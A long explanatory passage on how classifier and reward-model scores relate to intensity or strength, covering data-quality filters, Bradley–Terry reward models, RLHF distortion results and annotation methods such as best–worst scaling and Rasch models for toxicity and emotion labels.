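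Best-of-n can make any particular text at most n times as likely as before, so its divergence from the starting model can't exceed ln n. With 1,000 texts, that limit is 6.9 nats, while the model that wrote "charm" over and over reached 80 nats. The starting model also wrote every text that best-of-n chooses from, so gibberish is unlikely unless that model already produces it now and then.

If the developer only needs a positive review, they can avoid the problem with large n by discarding every text that scores below 0.8 and picking one of the rest at random. In the example, 90% of the chosen reviews would then be the subtle one and 10% the repetitive one, however many texts the model writes. This treats the score as evidence about the class, and the developer could instead choose among the remaining texts by a better criterion, such as a person's judgement of which is warmest.

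### Quality filters for training data

Developers also use classifiers for selection on a much larger scale, when they choose the data to train a language model. They collect vast numbers of web pages, many of them badly formatted or uninformative. They commonly train a classifier to distinguish a small, carefully chosen reference collection from ordinary web pages, then score every page and keep the top few per cent. The developers of GPT-3, Llama and PaLM all used some form of this method.

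People call the classifier's output a quality score, but it is the probability that a page comes from the reference collection. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, point out what this means for the ranking. Let h be how common a kind of page is in the reference collection, and c how common it is on the web. If the classifier learns from equal numbers of pages from each source, its ideal score is

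s = h / (h + c)

Suppose one kind of page makes up 10 in every million reference pages and 1 in every million web pages. Its score is 10/11, or 0.91. Another kind makes up 100 in every million reference pages and 50 in every million web pages, so its score is 100/150, or 0.67. The second kind is ten times as common in the reference collection, but it ranks lower because it is fifty times as common on the web. A page can therefore score high because it is unlike ordinary web text, even if it is not an especially good example of the reference text.

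Nait Saada and colleagues trained language models with 350 million parameters on differently filtered versions of a large web collection. Stricter filtering generally improved the models' accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions, but often made them worse at predicting the reference text. With two of the reference collections, models trained on the most strictly filtered pages predicted the reference text less well than a model trained on unfiltered pages. If the filter worked by finding pages like those in the reference collection, stricter filtering should have improved these predictions.

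Nait Saada and colleagues explain this by saying that the reference collections also contain poor text. When they divided one collection into ten parts by score, stricter filtering made models steadily better at predicting the highest-scoring part and much worse at predicting the lowest-scoring part. The lowest-scoring part resembled ordinary web pages, so the filter had removed similar pages from the training data. They conclude that these filters are mainly useful for removing bad text on a large scale, and they advise against using them to pick out a tiny "golden" subset.

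They also tested whether the scores rank text by quality. They argue that if one collection is better than another, a model trained on the better one should predict even the worse one at least as well as a model trained on the worse one does. This was mostly true when they lowered the quality of web pages by scrambling the words in some of them, but not when they ranked collections by the classifier's score.

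That is a demanding definition of quality. A chemistry textbook may be better training material than celebrity gossip, but training on it is unlikely to make a model good at predicting gossip. Failing the test suggests that the score partly reflects subject and style, which is how Nait Saada and colleagues also interpret the result. It doesn't prove that the score contains no information about quality.

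Some of their own results suggest that high scores are informative. They used a filter to select the top 20% of a web collection, treated the result as a new reference collection, and filtered the web again, keeping only the top 1%. A model trained on this smaller selection got 53.8% on ARC-Easy, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the new reference collection. Both selections were large enough to train the models without repeating any text. If the filter only removed rubbish, one might expect the gains to stop before it had discarded 99% of the pages.

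However, stricter filtering may instead have improved the models' results by making the training data more like common tests, since the highest-scoring pages tended to resemble the test questions. With a reference collection of mathematical web pages, accuracy fell again when the filter became too strict, probably because the remaining pages were too specialised. Whether the top 1% is better than the next 10% depends on what the model is for, and a developer can find out by training small models on each and comparing them on the intended task.

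## Reward models and the strength of a preference

The sentiment classifiers in the previous section scored one text at a time. Chatbot developers more often start from comparisons, partly because raters find it hard to grade single answers consistently. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between two responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the language model to increase the predicted reward. The reward model is a classifier whose labels usually record only which response people chose, so the difference between two rewards doesn't necessarily measure how much better one response is.

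### A classifier of pairs

A standard reward model gives each response a number, r. It turns two of these numbers into a prediction with an equation that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Training a reward model on pairwise preferences is logistic regression, with the difference between the two responses' rewards as the logit. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) describes it as training a binary classifier to tell the preferred response from the other one. Training uses the same cross-entropy loss as a classifier trained on comments labelled "toxic", so the penalty doesn't depend on whether the preferred response was slightly or vastly better.

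The reward gap, r(A) − r(B), is the log-odds that people choose A over B. A gap of 2.2 means that about 90% of people would choose A.

Only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt are meaningful here. Adding 100 to the reward of every response to one prompt changes none of the predicted choices. A response with a reward of 5 may therefore be worse than a response with a reward of 2 to another prompt, and neither number shows whether the response is good.

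### When the gap measures strength

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that the Bradley–Terry equation assumes the same Gumbel noise as the softmax function. Here the noise is in how a rater perceives the value of each response. If Δ is the true difference in value between two responses and s is the scale of the noise, the reward gap is Δ/s.

The gap is proportional to the strength of the preference when s is the same for every pair and rater. If s varies, a small but obvious improvement can produce a larger gap than a large but debatable one, as with the scores in the threshold model.

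In an example from *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025), nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with it, and accurate health information to dangerously wrong medical advice. Because the choice frequencies are almost identical, the Bradley–Terry model rates the two improvements as equally important.

Disagreement between people breaks the link even if nobody chooses by accident. Suppose that people vote on two pairs of responses, and that we somehow know how much better each person finds their favourite:

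| Pair | Votes | Log-odds | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 95% prefer A by 1 unit, 5% prefer B by 1 | 2.94 | 0.9 |
| C or D | 60% prefer C by 10 units, 40% prefer D by 1 | 0.41 | 5.6 |

The average gain from writing C instead of D is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1 = 5.6, about six times the gain from writing A instead of B. But the reward gap between C and D is only about one-seventh of the gap between A and B.

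This affects what a trained model writes. Suppose the starting model writes both responses to each prompt equally often, and training reaches the KL-penalised optimum with a penalty weight of 1. The model then writes A 95% of the time and C 60% of the time. If the reward were instead the average gain, it would write A 71% of the time and C 99.6% of the time. With a penalty weight of 0.1, it would write A and C more than 98% of the time under either reward. The error therefore matters most when the model can't improve everything at once.

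Weaker penalties don't help if the majority has the weaker preference. Suppose 60% of people prefer E to F by 1 unit and 40% prefer F to E by 10. The log-odds that a person prefers E are 0.41, so E gets the higher reward, but choosing E over F leaves people worse off by 3.4 units on average. More training on this reward makes the average result worse.

Whitfill and Slocum show that choices lose information even when only one person's preferences count. Their result therefore holds even if one defends the majority's choice on the grounds that averaging assumes one person's 10 units mean the same as another's. Suppose two models differ on two prompts, each better on one of them. One developer cares mainly about the first prompt and another mainly about the second, but both make the same choice on each prompt. Their data are identical, yet they want different models, so no training method that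 uses only the choices can satisfy both.

Such trade-offs happen in practice. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out examples during training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that applies the Bradley–Terry equation to the language model instead of a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than at the start.

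### How much average utility RLHF can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how badly disagreement among users can mislead training. It assumes that each user assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1, and chooses A over B with probability sigmoid(β(u(A) − u(B))). Here β measures how reliably people choose the response they value more, and is unrelated to the weight of a KL penalty. If someone would choose a response with utility 0 over one with utility 1 1% of the time, β is ln 99, or about 4.6.

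The distortion of a training method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect. Gölz and colleagues prove that when each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which they abbreviate to (1/2 + o(1))β, where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as β grows.

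The proof uses a population whose votes don't show which response has the highest average utility. Suppose β is 4.6 and about 19% of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one cancel, so every comparison splits 50–50. But the special response has an average utility of 0.187, compared with 0.081 for any other. A method that uses only the votes can only pick at random, and with many responses it will almost always pick the wrong one. This happens because the choice probability saturates. A utility difference of 1 is ten times as large as one of 0.1, but it moves the probability only about four times as far from one half.

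Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It searches, without fitting rewards, for a model that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other model within the permitted distance from the starting model. At a β of 4.6, its distortion is at most 2.34, so it achieves at least 43% of the best possible average utility.

RLHF does worse, and DPO has the same results in this analysis. Without a limit on how far the model can move, RLHF's distortion is at least about β when β is large, and never more than the square of the Nash bound. At a β of 4.6, that square is 5.5. With a limit on the KL divergence, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. If the two responses in a comparison aren't drawn independently, there may be no bound.

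The exponential result comes from a population in which most people like response c best, like response a slightly, and don't like response b at all. A tiny minority likes only b. Nearly every comparison is against c, which usually wins, but b loses slightly less often than a because the minority strongly prefers it to c. RLHF therefore gives b a higher reward than a. If the starting model almost never writes c, the KL limit keeps c rare, and RLHF picks b even though a has a far higher average utility.

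This example requires comparison data full of a response that the starting model hardly ever writes. Developers often compare responses from the model they are training, and for that case Gölz and colleagues leave open how far RLHF's distortion can exceed the lower bound of about β. They also study one prompt at a time and assume unlimited flexibility in how the model responds to it. They give every user the same β, so their results cover disagreement between users but not differences in how noisy their choices are. All the figures are worst cases, and typical losses could be much smaller.

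Average utility can also be high when one group is badly served. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that the Nash guarantee holds for the whole population but not for subgroups within it. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) presents a way to recover the direction in which average utility rises without estimating each group's preferences. The method can avoid a worst-case loss because it makes further assumptions about how preferences vary.

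### Response times and agreement as signs of strength

People often choose faster when they have a strong preference, so response times could partly indicate how strong a preference is. But some raters are quick at everything, and some responses take longer to read. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) therefore compares times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those by one rater. It ranks the choices in each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give faster choices larger reward gaps. Only the order of the times matters, so a rater who takes twice as long over everything doesn't distort the results. For a group with one comparison, the method reduces to Bradley–Terry.

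Kaufmann and colleagues introduce the Pearson Distance Correlation (PDC) to check whether a model has learned how strong preferences are. It correlates the true and predicted sizes of the utility difference across many pairs of items, ignoring which item in each pair has the higher utility. A PDC of 1 is ideal, and 0 means the model has learned nothing about the size of these differences.

The researchers tested ResponseRank on simulated choices and response times, where the true utilities are known. It matched the accuracy and PDC of a Bradley–Terry model with 61–83% as much data. With all the data, its average PDC was between 0.56 and 0.68 across three kinds of simulation, compared with 0.50 to 0.53 for Bradley–Terry. Shuffling the response times lowered its PDC to below 0.3, so the gain came from the times.

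An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model learned a fair amount about preference strength from choices alone. In one simulation the choice always went to the item with the higher utility, so there were no choice frequencies to learn from, and the PDC was still 0.53. The information must have come from fitting many comparisons at once. If A beats B and B beats C, the gap between A and C has to be the sum of the other two gaps, and a smooth network gives similar items similar rewards. But the simulated utilities came from a small neural network much like the one that learned them, and human preferences may not fit such a network as well.

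On real comparisons of chatbot responses, response times didn't help. The raters had also answered other questions about each pair, which probably obscured how long the choice itself took. Using the raters' own statements that a preference was "slight" or "clear" raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Using agreement among four raters raised it by 3.0 points.

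That gain is useful, but it is weak evidence that the model learned strength of preference. Agreement is a form of rater share, and in the two-pair example it would score A over B much higher than C over D. It may have helped by directing training towards reliable labels. RewardBench 2 can't show whether the model learned strength, because it tests whether a reward model picks the right response. Nobody can calculate an exact PDC on real data either without knowing people's true utilities.

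### Clamping preferences that come from a model

A language model can also make the comparisons, as in Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2022 method for training a chatbot to be harmless. The researchers gave a feedback model a conversation, a written principle and two possible responses, and asked it which response fitted the principle better. They used the probabilities of its two answers as targets for the reward model. If the feedback model gave one response a probability of 0.7, they trained the reward model to predict 0.7 instead of 1.

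When the feedback model answered immediately, its probabilities were fairly well calibrated, and using them gave much better results than rounding them to 0 or 1. When the model reasoned in writing first, the reasoning usually stated which response was better, so the probabilities for the answer that followed were close to 0 or 1. They reflected how predictable the answer was from the reasoning and had little to do with how much less harmful one response was than the other.

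Training on these extreme targets taught the chatbot to give more extreme responses. The researchers therefore clamped the probabilities, moving any value outside a fixed range to the nearest end of it. A range of 20–80% helped slightly, and 40–60% helped more. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a target of 0.99 corresponds to a reward gap of 4.6, and a target of 0.60 to a gap of 0.41.

Clamping limits the damage from overconfidence but adds no information about how strong a preference is. Nearly all the original values were extreme, so nearly all of them became 0.40 or 0.60 after clamping. A choice between a polite refusal and instructions for a bomb would get the same target as a choice between two slightly different refusals.

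Developers can get intermediate values by having the model reason several times and counting how often it picks each response, but that count measures how consistent its verdicts are. Some newer reward models ask for a rating instead. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes one that takes the probabilities a language model gives to the ratings 1 to 9 and uses the mean rating as the reward. If the model gives a probability of 0.2 to a rating of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the reward is 7.1. Using only the most likely rating produced many ties and lowered benchmark results by 8.7% to 17.5%. This model rates a response without first reasoning in writing, which avoids the problem that led to clamping. If it reasoned first, its rating probabilities could collapse in the same way.

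### Adding degree to pairs

Another solution is to keep the comparisons but ask raters how much better the winner is. Afsharrad and colleagues describe three common ways of using such grades:

- The developers of Meta's Llama 2 tried subtracting a margin from the reward gap before calculating the penalty. The margin was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better".
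- The developers of HelpSteer2, a collection of graded comparisons, multiplied the penalty by 3, 2 or 1 depending on the grade.
- Soft labels replace the target of 1 with a lower probability, such as 0.95 for "significantly better" and 0.75 for "slightly better".

Afsharrad and colleagues criticise all three because someone has to choose the numbers without a model of how people grade pairs. They propose ordinal regression instead, which divides the scale of reward gaps into intervals, one for each grade, and assumes that a rater gives the grade whose interval contains the gap plus noise. The interval boundaries are learned during training, along with the rewards.

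The two-pair example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose people who prefer a response by 1 unit call it "slightly better", those who prefer it by 10 call it "significantly better", and the boundaries for ordinal regression lie at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 in each direction. The table shows the reward gap that minimises each penalty. The last row uses the squared error between the gap and the grades themselves, counted as 1 for "slightly" and 3 for "significantly".

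| Training method | Gap, A over B | Gap, C over D |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 2.94 | 0.41 |
| Margin | 3.90 | 2.40 |
| Multiplied penalty | 2.94 | 1.50 |
| Soft labels | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Ordinal regression | 0.92 | 2.09 |
| Squared error on grades | 0.90 | 1.40 |

Only the last two methods give C over D a larger gap than A over B, though the other methods that use grades bring the two closer. A margin increases the gap for strong preferences but doesn't limit it for weak ones, so 95% agreement on a slight preference still produces a large gap. Even multiplying the penalty by the true strengths of 10 and 1 would raise the C–D gap only to 2.71. Ordinal regression treats "slightly better" as evidence of a small gap and penalises a gap that is too large. Its estimate still falls far short of the true gain of 5.6, because the scale has no grade above "significantly better".

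Afsharrad and colleagues compared ordinal regression with three older methods by training three language models on two datasets and testing them on two benchmarks. The best version of ordinal regression had the highest average score in 7 of the 12 combinations, and one of the older methods did in 4.

These benchmarks mostly test whether a model can tell which response is better, so the researchers also tested how well the models predicted the grade, on a seven-level scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". Ordinal regression predicted the exact level for 29.7% of 448 new pairs and came within one level for 72.5%. When the researchers fitted boundaries to the rewards from models already trained with the older methods, the best of these models reached only 16.1% and 48.7%. Fitting new boundaries, like recalibrating a classifier, couldn't correct reward gaps that were in the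 wrong order.

Afsharrad and colleagues also report that when their model scored the wrong response higher, the average reward gap was 0.50, compared with 3.83 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. This comparison is harder to interpret because the two models' rewards may be on different scales. Their method includes a penalty that keeps the boundaries from growing, which probably also shrinks the gaps when the model ranks the responses correctly.

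Margins can also make a reward model more accurate without any information about strength, so better accuracy doesn't show that a margin has captured strength. In *ChARM*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models for chatbots that play fictional characters. They calculated each margin from how much more likely the model found the preferred response than the rejected one, which they describe as the model's confidence in the pair. Together with a method for adding training data, these margins raised agreement with human choices by an average of 13 percentage points over plain Bradley–Terry, and most of the gain remained without the added data. The margins were meant to reflect how far apart the responses are in quality, but they came from the model's confidence, without any human grades of strength.

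The reward model that rates responses from 1 to 9 allows a more direct comparison. After training on mixed data, plain Bradley–Terry scored 66.3 on a role-playing test, and Bradley–Terry with a margin scored 67.9. The rating model scored only 68.1, but reached 70.2 when it also learned from labels marking each response as good, normal or bad. Adding these quality labels apparently helped more than using nine ratings as the output.

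Training on pairs still pushes this model towards the ends of its scale, because it can always increase the predicted chance of a win by rating the winner higher and the loser lower. The quality labels partly counter this by tying good responses to ratings of 7 to 9 and bad ones to ratings of 1 to 3. This makes a rating more meaningful by itself, but the labels don't distinguish a good response from an excellent one.

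Whitfill and Slocum asked raters how much they would pay for the better response, rather than just which response was better, and fitted reward gaps to these amounts by minimizing squared error. The squared error in predicting the amounts for new pairs was 56% lower than with DPO. Some of that reduction may come from the units, since DPO was not trained on the amounts.

The model trained on the amounts raters would pay favoured the preferred response in 51.6% of new pairs, about as often as the DPO model, at 51.1%. When pairs were weighted by those amounts, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%, so the model trained on amounts made more of its mistakes on pairs where they mattered less to the raters. On pairs that differed mainly in style, DPO did better, with 66.7% against 55.6%.

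## Collecting labels that record intensity

Asking raters what they would pay for the better of two responses is an unusual way to record degree. Researchers who study toxicity or emotion more often ask raters to grade texts on a scale or compare several texts. Either way, they first have to decide what the scale measures.

### What "severe" means

A text can be severe because it offends people, is likely to lead to harm, is explicit or will reach many people. An obscene insult sent to one person is explicit and offensive, but a calmly worded post promoting a fake cancer cure to a million readers could do far more damage.

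*Objectionable Online Content* (2021), a white paper, compares violence in war films and superhero films. War films usually contain more graphic violence, but most of them show that it has terrible consequences. Superhero films often show violence as justified and free of consequences for the hero, which may encourage imitation. Which genre is more severe therefore depends on whether severity means explicitness or influence on behaviour.

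One number can easily mix these dimensions. *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (2026) grades passages from Punjabi songs as mild, moderate or severe. A single profanity is mild, sustained glorification is moderate, and explicit violence, named targets, graphic content and incitement are all severe. The grade therefore depends on length, explicitness, the choice of target and the likely consequences. A separate label records whether the harmful meaning is explicit or implicit, so users can check whether severity mostly follows explicitness. Yin and colleagues' severity levels for chatbot answers also combine several considerations.

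Emotion labels also need to specify whether raters are judging the writer's emotion or the reader's. A reporter's flat account of a massacre expresses little emotion but may cause a lot of it in readers. In a set of emotion tasks described below, raters judged each tweet writer's state of mind, and a model trained on their answers would correctly give the reporter's account a low score.

It is safer to grade each dimension separately and then combine the grades with weights that everyone can see. A platform can measure reach without raters by counting views.

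### Rating scales with written levels

On a rating scale, each rater reads one text and chooses a level, and researchers usually average the ratings. Written definitions give the levels a meaning that doesn't depend on the other texts. On the clinical scale for posts about suicide, for example, a post whose writer is considering a method should be rated "Behavior" even if every other post in the collection is more alarming.

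Many definitions are much vaguer, leaving each rater to decide how angry "moderate anger" is. *Enhancing Multi-Label Emotion Analysis and Corresponding Intensities for Ethiopian Languages* (2025) describes levels of no, slight, moderate and high emotion. Three to five trained raters graded each text, and their agreement on intensity was only moderate. The scale for the *BRIGHTER* emotion datasets in 28 languages (Abdulmumin, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) also runs from no emotion (0) to high intensity (3), according to *Team A at SemEval-2025 Task 11* (2025).

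The middle option on a scale can also record uncertainty instead of intensity. According to *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), the raters for Civil Comments could choose "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic". "Hard to say" expresses uncertainty, not mild toxicity, even though it is listed between "toxic" and "not toxic". Yue kept the same order in one of the prompts for language models. The main toxicity score in Civil Comments is the share of raters who chose either "toxic" or "very toxic", so it discards much of the intensity they recorded.

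*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) uses a dataset in which raters answered "no", "maybe" or "yes" to whether a text was offensive, and converts these answers to 0, 1 and 2. A remark then gets a 1 whether the rater is sure it is slightly offensive or can't tell if it is a vicious attack or a joke. Asking raters separately how certain they are would distinguish these two cases.

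Raters are inconsistent even with good definitions. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, had people rate words and phrases from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive). They showed 180 of the terms to the same raters twice, a few minutes to a few days apart. The second rating differed from the first 37% of the time, by an average of 1.27 points. Raters also use scales differently. Some avoid the extremes, and two people who like the word "good" equally may give it a 7 and an 8 out of 9.

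### Paired comparisons

In a paired comparison, a rater sees two texts and chooses the more intense one. Researchers collect many such choices and use them to fit a score for each text, for example with the Bradley–Terry model. Raters don't have to use a scale consistently from one day to the next. A rater who has become used to abuse after reading a lot of it can still tell which of two comments is worse.

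However, comparisons give only relative results. They can put a thousand harmless comments in order without showing that all of them are harmless. They can also require a huge number of answers, because N texts form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. The 3,207 terms in Kiritchenko and Mohammad's study would form more than 5 million pairs.

Researchers usually compare only a sample of the pairs. The roughly 14,000 Wikipedia discussion comments in Jigsaw's severity contest could form 98 million pairs. Das, Saha and Das (2022) report in *Which one is more toxic?* that entrants received about 30,000 rated pairs to check their models, and that the winner's scores agreed with the raters 81.39% of the time. A perfect result was probably impossible because Jigsaw measured average agreement with the raters, and several raters often judged the same pair. If they split two to one, no ranking can agree with more than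 two-thirds of them.

Das and colleagues examined the 100 pairs on which their best single model disagreed most strongly with the raters. They blamed the raters for 68 errors and the model for 3, and considered the comments equally toxic in the other 29 pairs. Because they were judging their own model, and the contest's raters had followed their own ideas of toxicity, some of the 68 "errors" may have been differences of opinion. The 29 ties suggest another, simpler problem, since the raters had to choose one comment even when neither was worse. *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content* (2025) includes a prompt that lets a language model answer "NONE" when asked which of two texts is more harmful.

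The contest came with no training data, so Das and colleagues made their own severity scores from older yes/no labels. They gave each label a weight, such as 4 for toxic, 5 for obscene, 6 for an insult and 8 for a threat, and added up the weights for each comment. A comment labelled toxic, obscene and insulting scores 15, while one labelled toxic and a threat scores 12. Despite this odd ranking, their best model trained on these scores agreed with the raters 80.2% of the time, compared with 79.5% for the same type of model trained on graded offensiveness scores from Reddit.

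This result shows that graded labels don't guarantee a better ranking. But the yes/no labels had an advantage in the comparison because they came from Wikipedia, like the contest's comments, and covered about 230,000 comments, many times more than the Reddit scores did.

### Best–worst scaling

Best–worst scaling gets more information from each answer. A rater sees four texts and picks the most intense and the least intense. If the rater picks A as the most intense and D as the least, those two choices rank A above B, C and D, and B and C above D, which settles five of the six possible pairs.

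Researchers usually make about twice as many sets of four as there are texts, so that each text appears in eight different sets. The score is

score = share of times chosen as most intense − share of times chosen as least intense

Suppose one rater judges each set, and a comment is the most intense in five of its eight sets and the least intense in one. Its score is 5/8 − 1/8 = 0.5. Scores run from −1 to 1.

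Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared this method with their nine-point rating scale, using the same 3,207 terms and the same number of answers, about 64,000, for each. To measure split-half reliability, they randomly divided each method's answers into two halves, calculated scores from each half and correlated the two sets of scores. They repeated this 100 times and averaged the correlations.

| Terms | Best–worst scaling | Rating scale |
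|---|---|---|
| All terms | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Single words | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Phrases with words such as "might" or "should" | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Phrases with a negation | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Positive phrases with a negation, such as "nothing wrong" | 0.79 | 0.17 |

The overall difference is small, but the difference for complicated phrases is large, and toxic comments are usually more like complicated phrases than single words. Best–worst scaling also reached a reliability of 0.95 with 30% as many answers. However, each answer involves reading four terms instead of one, so raters would read 1.2 times as many terms in total. This hardly matters for single words but could make the method more work for long posts. Kiritchenko and Mohammad didn't measure how much effort each kind of answer took.

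*Ruddit* (Hada, Sudhir et al., 2021) used the method to score 6,000 Reddit comments from −1 (most supportive) to 1 (most offensive). Six raters judged each set, and each comment's score is based on 48 judgements. The split-half reliability was 0.88, which is high for material this subjective.

Even highly reliable scores may not measure every kind of severity. The score was 0.604 for a comment telling Trump supporters to kill themselves painfully and 0.958 for a stream of obscene insults in an argument about Joe Biden. That order is reasonable for offensiveness, which Hada and colleagues defined broadly enough to include name-calling, anger and hurtful sarcasm, but it would be poor for finding encouragement of self-harm.

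The method has also worked for emotions. *SemEval-2018 Task 1* (Mohammad, Bravo-Marquez and colleagues, 2018) describes a competition based on about 22,000 English, Arabic and Spanish tweets and 700,000 answers from raters. The raters compared tweets for anger, fear, joy, sadness and overall positivity, and split-half reliability for the English tweets ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. The best system's predictions of emotion intensity correlated with the English scores at 0.80 on average. The correlation was 0.64 in the upper half of the scale, although a narrower range of scores tends to lower any correlation.

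Best–worst scores depend on which other comments are in the collection. If the rudest comment in a very polite forum is "That's a bit silly", it will score close to 1. The scores can also saturate, because a comment that raters choose as the most offensive in every set gets 1, however much more offensive it is than the others.

To give the scores a fixed meaning, Mohammad and colleagues read the tweets in order of intensity, independently marked where no, low, moderate and high emotion began, and agreed on the boundaries. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), which measures the intensity of praise, instead rescales best–worst scores linearly to a range of 1 to 7. A 7 therefore means that a sentence was judged more intense than the sentences it was compared with, not that it meets a definition of extreme praise.

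Best–worst scaling is also less precise in the middle of the scale. A rater's choices always leave the two middle texts in a set unranked against each other. Scores in the middle also depend more on which texts happen to share a set. If raters never make mistakes, the most offensive comment in the collection is chosen as most offensive in all eight of its sets, whatever the other comments are. A comment exactly in the middle will, on average, be the most offensive in one set and the least offensive in another, for a score of 0. But if it happens to be grouped with three milder comments twice and never with three more offensive ones, it scores 0.25.

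Hada and colleagues found that their models also made larger errors in the middle of the scale, which they attribute to a lack of obvious wording. Noisier labels may also contribute. A platform that must distinguish moderate from severe comments could put comments near that boundary into additional sets.

### Rasch models and strict raters

Average ratings are unfair when different people rate different texts, since a comment can look mild just because its raters were hard to shock. Rasch models, a family of item response models first used for tests, correct for this by estimating each text's intensity and each rater's strictness together.

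Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, began by describing a range from supportive speech, through neutral and hostile speech, to support for genocide. They then wrote ten questions about different parts of that range, such as whether a comment is disrespectful, insulting or dehumanising, or calls for violence. A total of 11,143 raters answered them for 50,070 comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter. The model predicts each answer with the equation

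ln(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

The left side is the log-odds that a rater chooses level k over the level below it. On the right, θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how hateful a comment has to be to score high on that question, α is the rater's strictness, or reluctance to give high ratings, and τₖ is the extra difficulty of reaching level k.

Suppose a comment has a θ of 2, the question has a δ of 0.5, and τₖ is 0. A rater with an α of −0.5 has log-odds of 2 of choosing the higher level, and so chooses it 88% of the time. A stricter rater with an α of 1.5 has log-odds of 0 and chooses it 50% of the time. The two raters will often give different answers, but both sets of answers are evidence about the same θ.

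The model can separate a comment's mildness from a rater's strictness only if raters score some of the same comments. Each rater therefore got 20 ordinary comments and 6 from a shared reference set of 70, and several people rated each ordinary comment. These overlaps linked all the raters.

*The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) reports that the raters agreed poorly, with a Krippendorff's alpha below 0.5 on the individual questions. Yet Kennedy and colleagues report a reliability of 94% for the final scores. Both figures can be right because alpha falls when one rater is consistently stricter than another, while the Rasch model adjusts for such differences. The final score also combines many answers, which cancels some of the noise.

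However, that figure comes from the 39,565 comments that remained after Sachdeva and colleagues excluded about a quarter of the raters. The reasons for exclusion included finishing too quickly and giving answers much more random than the model predicted. Most of these raters were probably careless, but someone with sincere and unusual views could also fail the randomness check.

The model also assumes that all the questions measure one thing. If the same raters give two comments the same total number of points, the comments get the same θ, whichever questions the points came from. Sachdeva and colleagues describe merging some answer levels to improve the model, after which a rater can give 21 points in total. Violence and genocide contribute at most one point each, while insult and humiliation together contribute up to five. A call for extermination in bureaucratic language could therefore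 score below crude abuse, if raters don't also consider the call insulting or humiliating. The equation also has no term for a comment's ambiguity, so a moderately hateful comment can get the same θ as one that some raters find extremely hateful and others harmless.

Even so, the scale records something that an ordinary toxicity score misses. Jigsaw's toxicity score correlated with θ at 0.655, while models that Kennedy and colleagues trained on the corpus reached about 0.84. Graded labels may explain only part of the gap, because those models had the advantage of learning from the same collection and toxicity isn't quite the same as hatefulness.

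Rasch models can also treat a language model as one more rater with its own strictness. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies this idea to language models' ratings of the 70 reference comments and 5,990 others.

### What graded labels cost

The table compares the work involved in labelling 6,000 comments with typical versions of each method.

| Method | What each answer involves | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
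| Rating scale, five raters | Reading one comment and choosing a level | 30,000 |
| Every possible pair, one rater | Reading two comments and choosing one | 17,997,000 |
| Best–worst scaling, 12,000 sets, four raters | Reading four comments and choosing two | 48,000 |
| Rasch model, ten questions, four raters | Answering one question about a comment | 240,000 |

Kennedy and colleagues paid each rater $7 to label comments for the hate-speech corpus, which comes to about $78,000 in total, or $1.56 per comment.

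*Objectionable Online Content* accepts that severity is continuous but recommends first labelling whether content is objectionable and leaving severity for later. This makes sense if nobody can detect the content yet. But someone who has just decided that a post breaks a rule has already read it, so having them choose a severity level takes less work than having another person read the post later. A platform could also reserve the more expensive methods for a small test set and use a simple rating scale for the rest.

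### Disagreement about values

Careful raters working from clear definitions would still disagree about some comments. Zhang and Çöltekin cite a comment that tells men not to call their girlfriends "bitches and hoes". Three raters gave it 0 for offensiveness and two gave it 2. Some apparently objected to the words, while others noticed that the writer was criticising their use. The average is 0.8, the same as for a comment rated 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, on which the raters nearly agree.

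Zhang and Çöltekin propose an opposition index to tell such cases apart:

index = 2 × min(share of low ratings, share of high ratings) × (1 − share of middle ratings)

The comment about girlfriends gets 2 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.8, and the other comment gets 0 because nobody gave it a high rating. Best–worst scores hide the same kind of conflict. A comment scores 0 if raters choose it as the most offensive 24 times out of 48 and as the least offensive the other 24 times, which is the same score as a comment nobody chooses.

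Some researchers remove texts that annotators disagree about. Mohammad and Kiritchenko, in *Understanding Emotions*, argue against this because the remaining texts tend to be simple, while a system in use will also have to process subtle ones. Removing the disputed texts would also discard many of the ambiguous texts on which confidence and intensity differ most.

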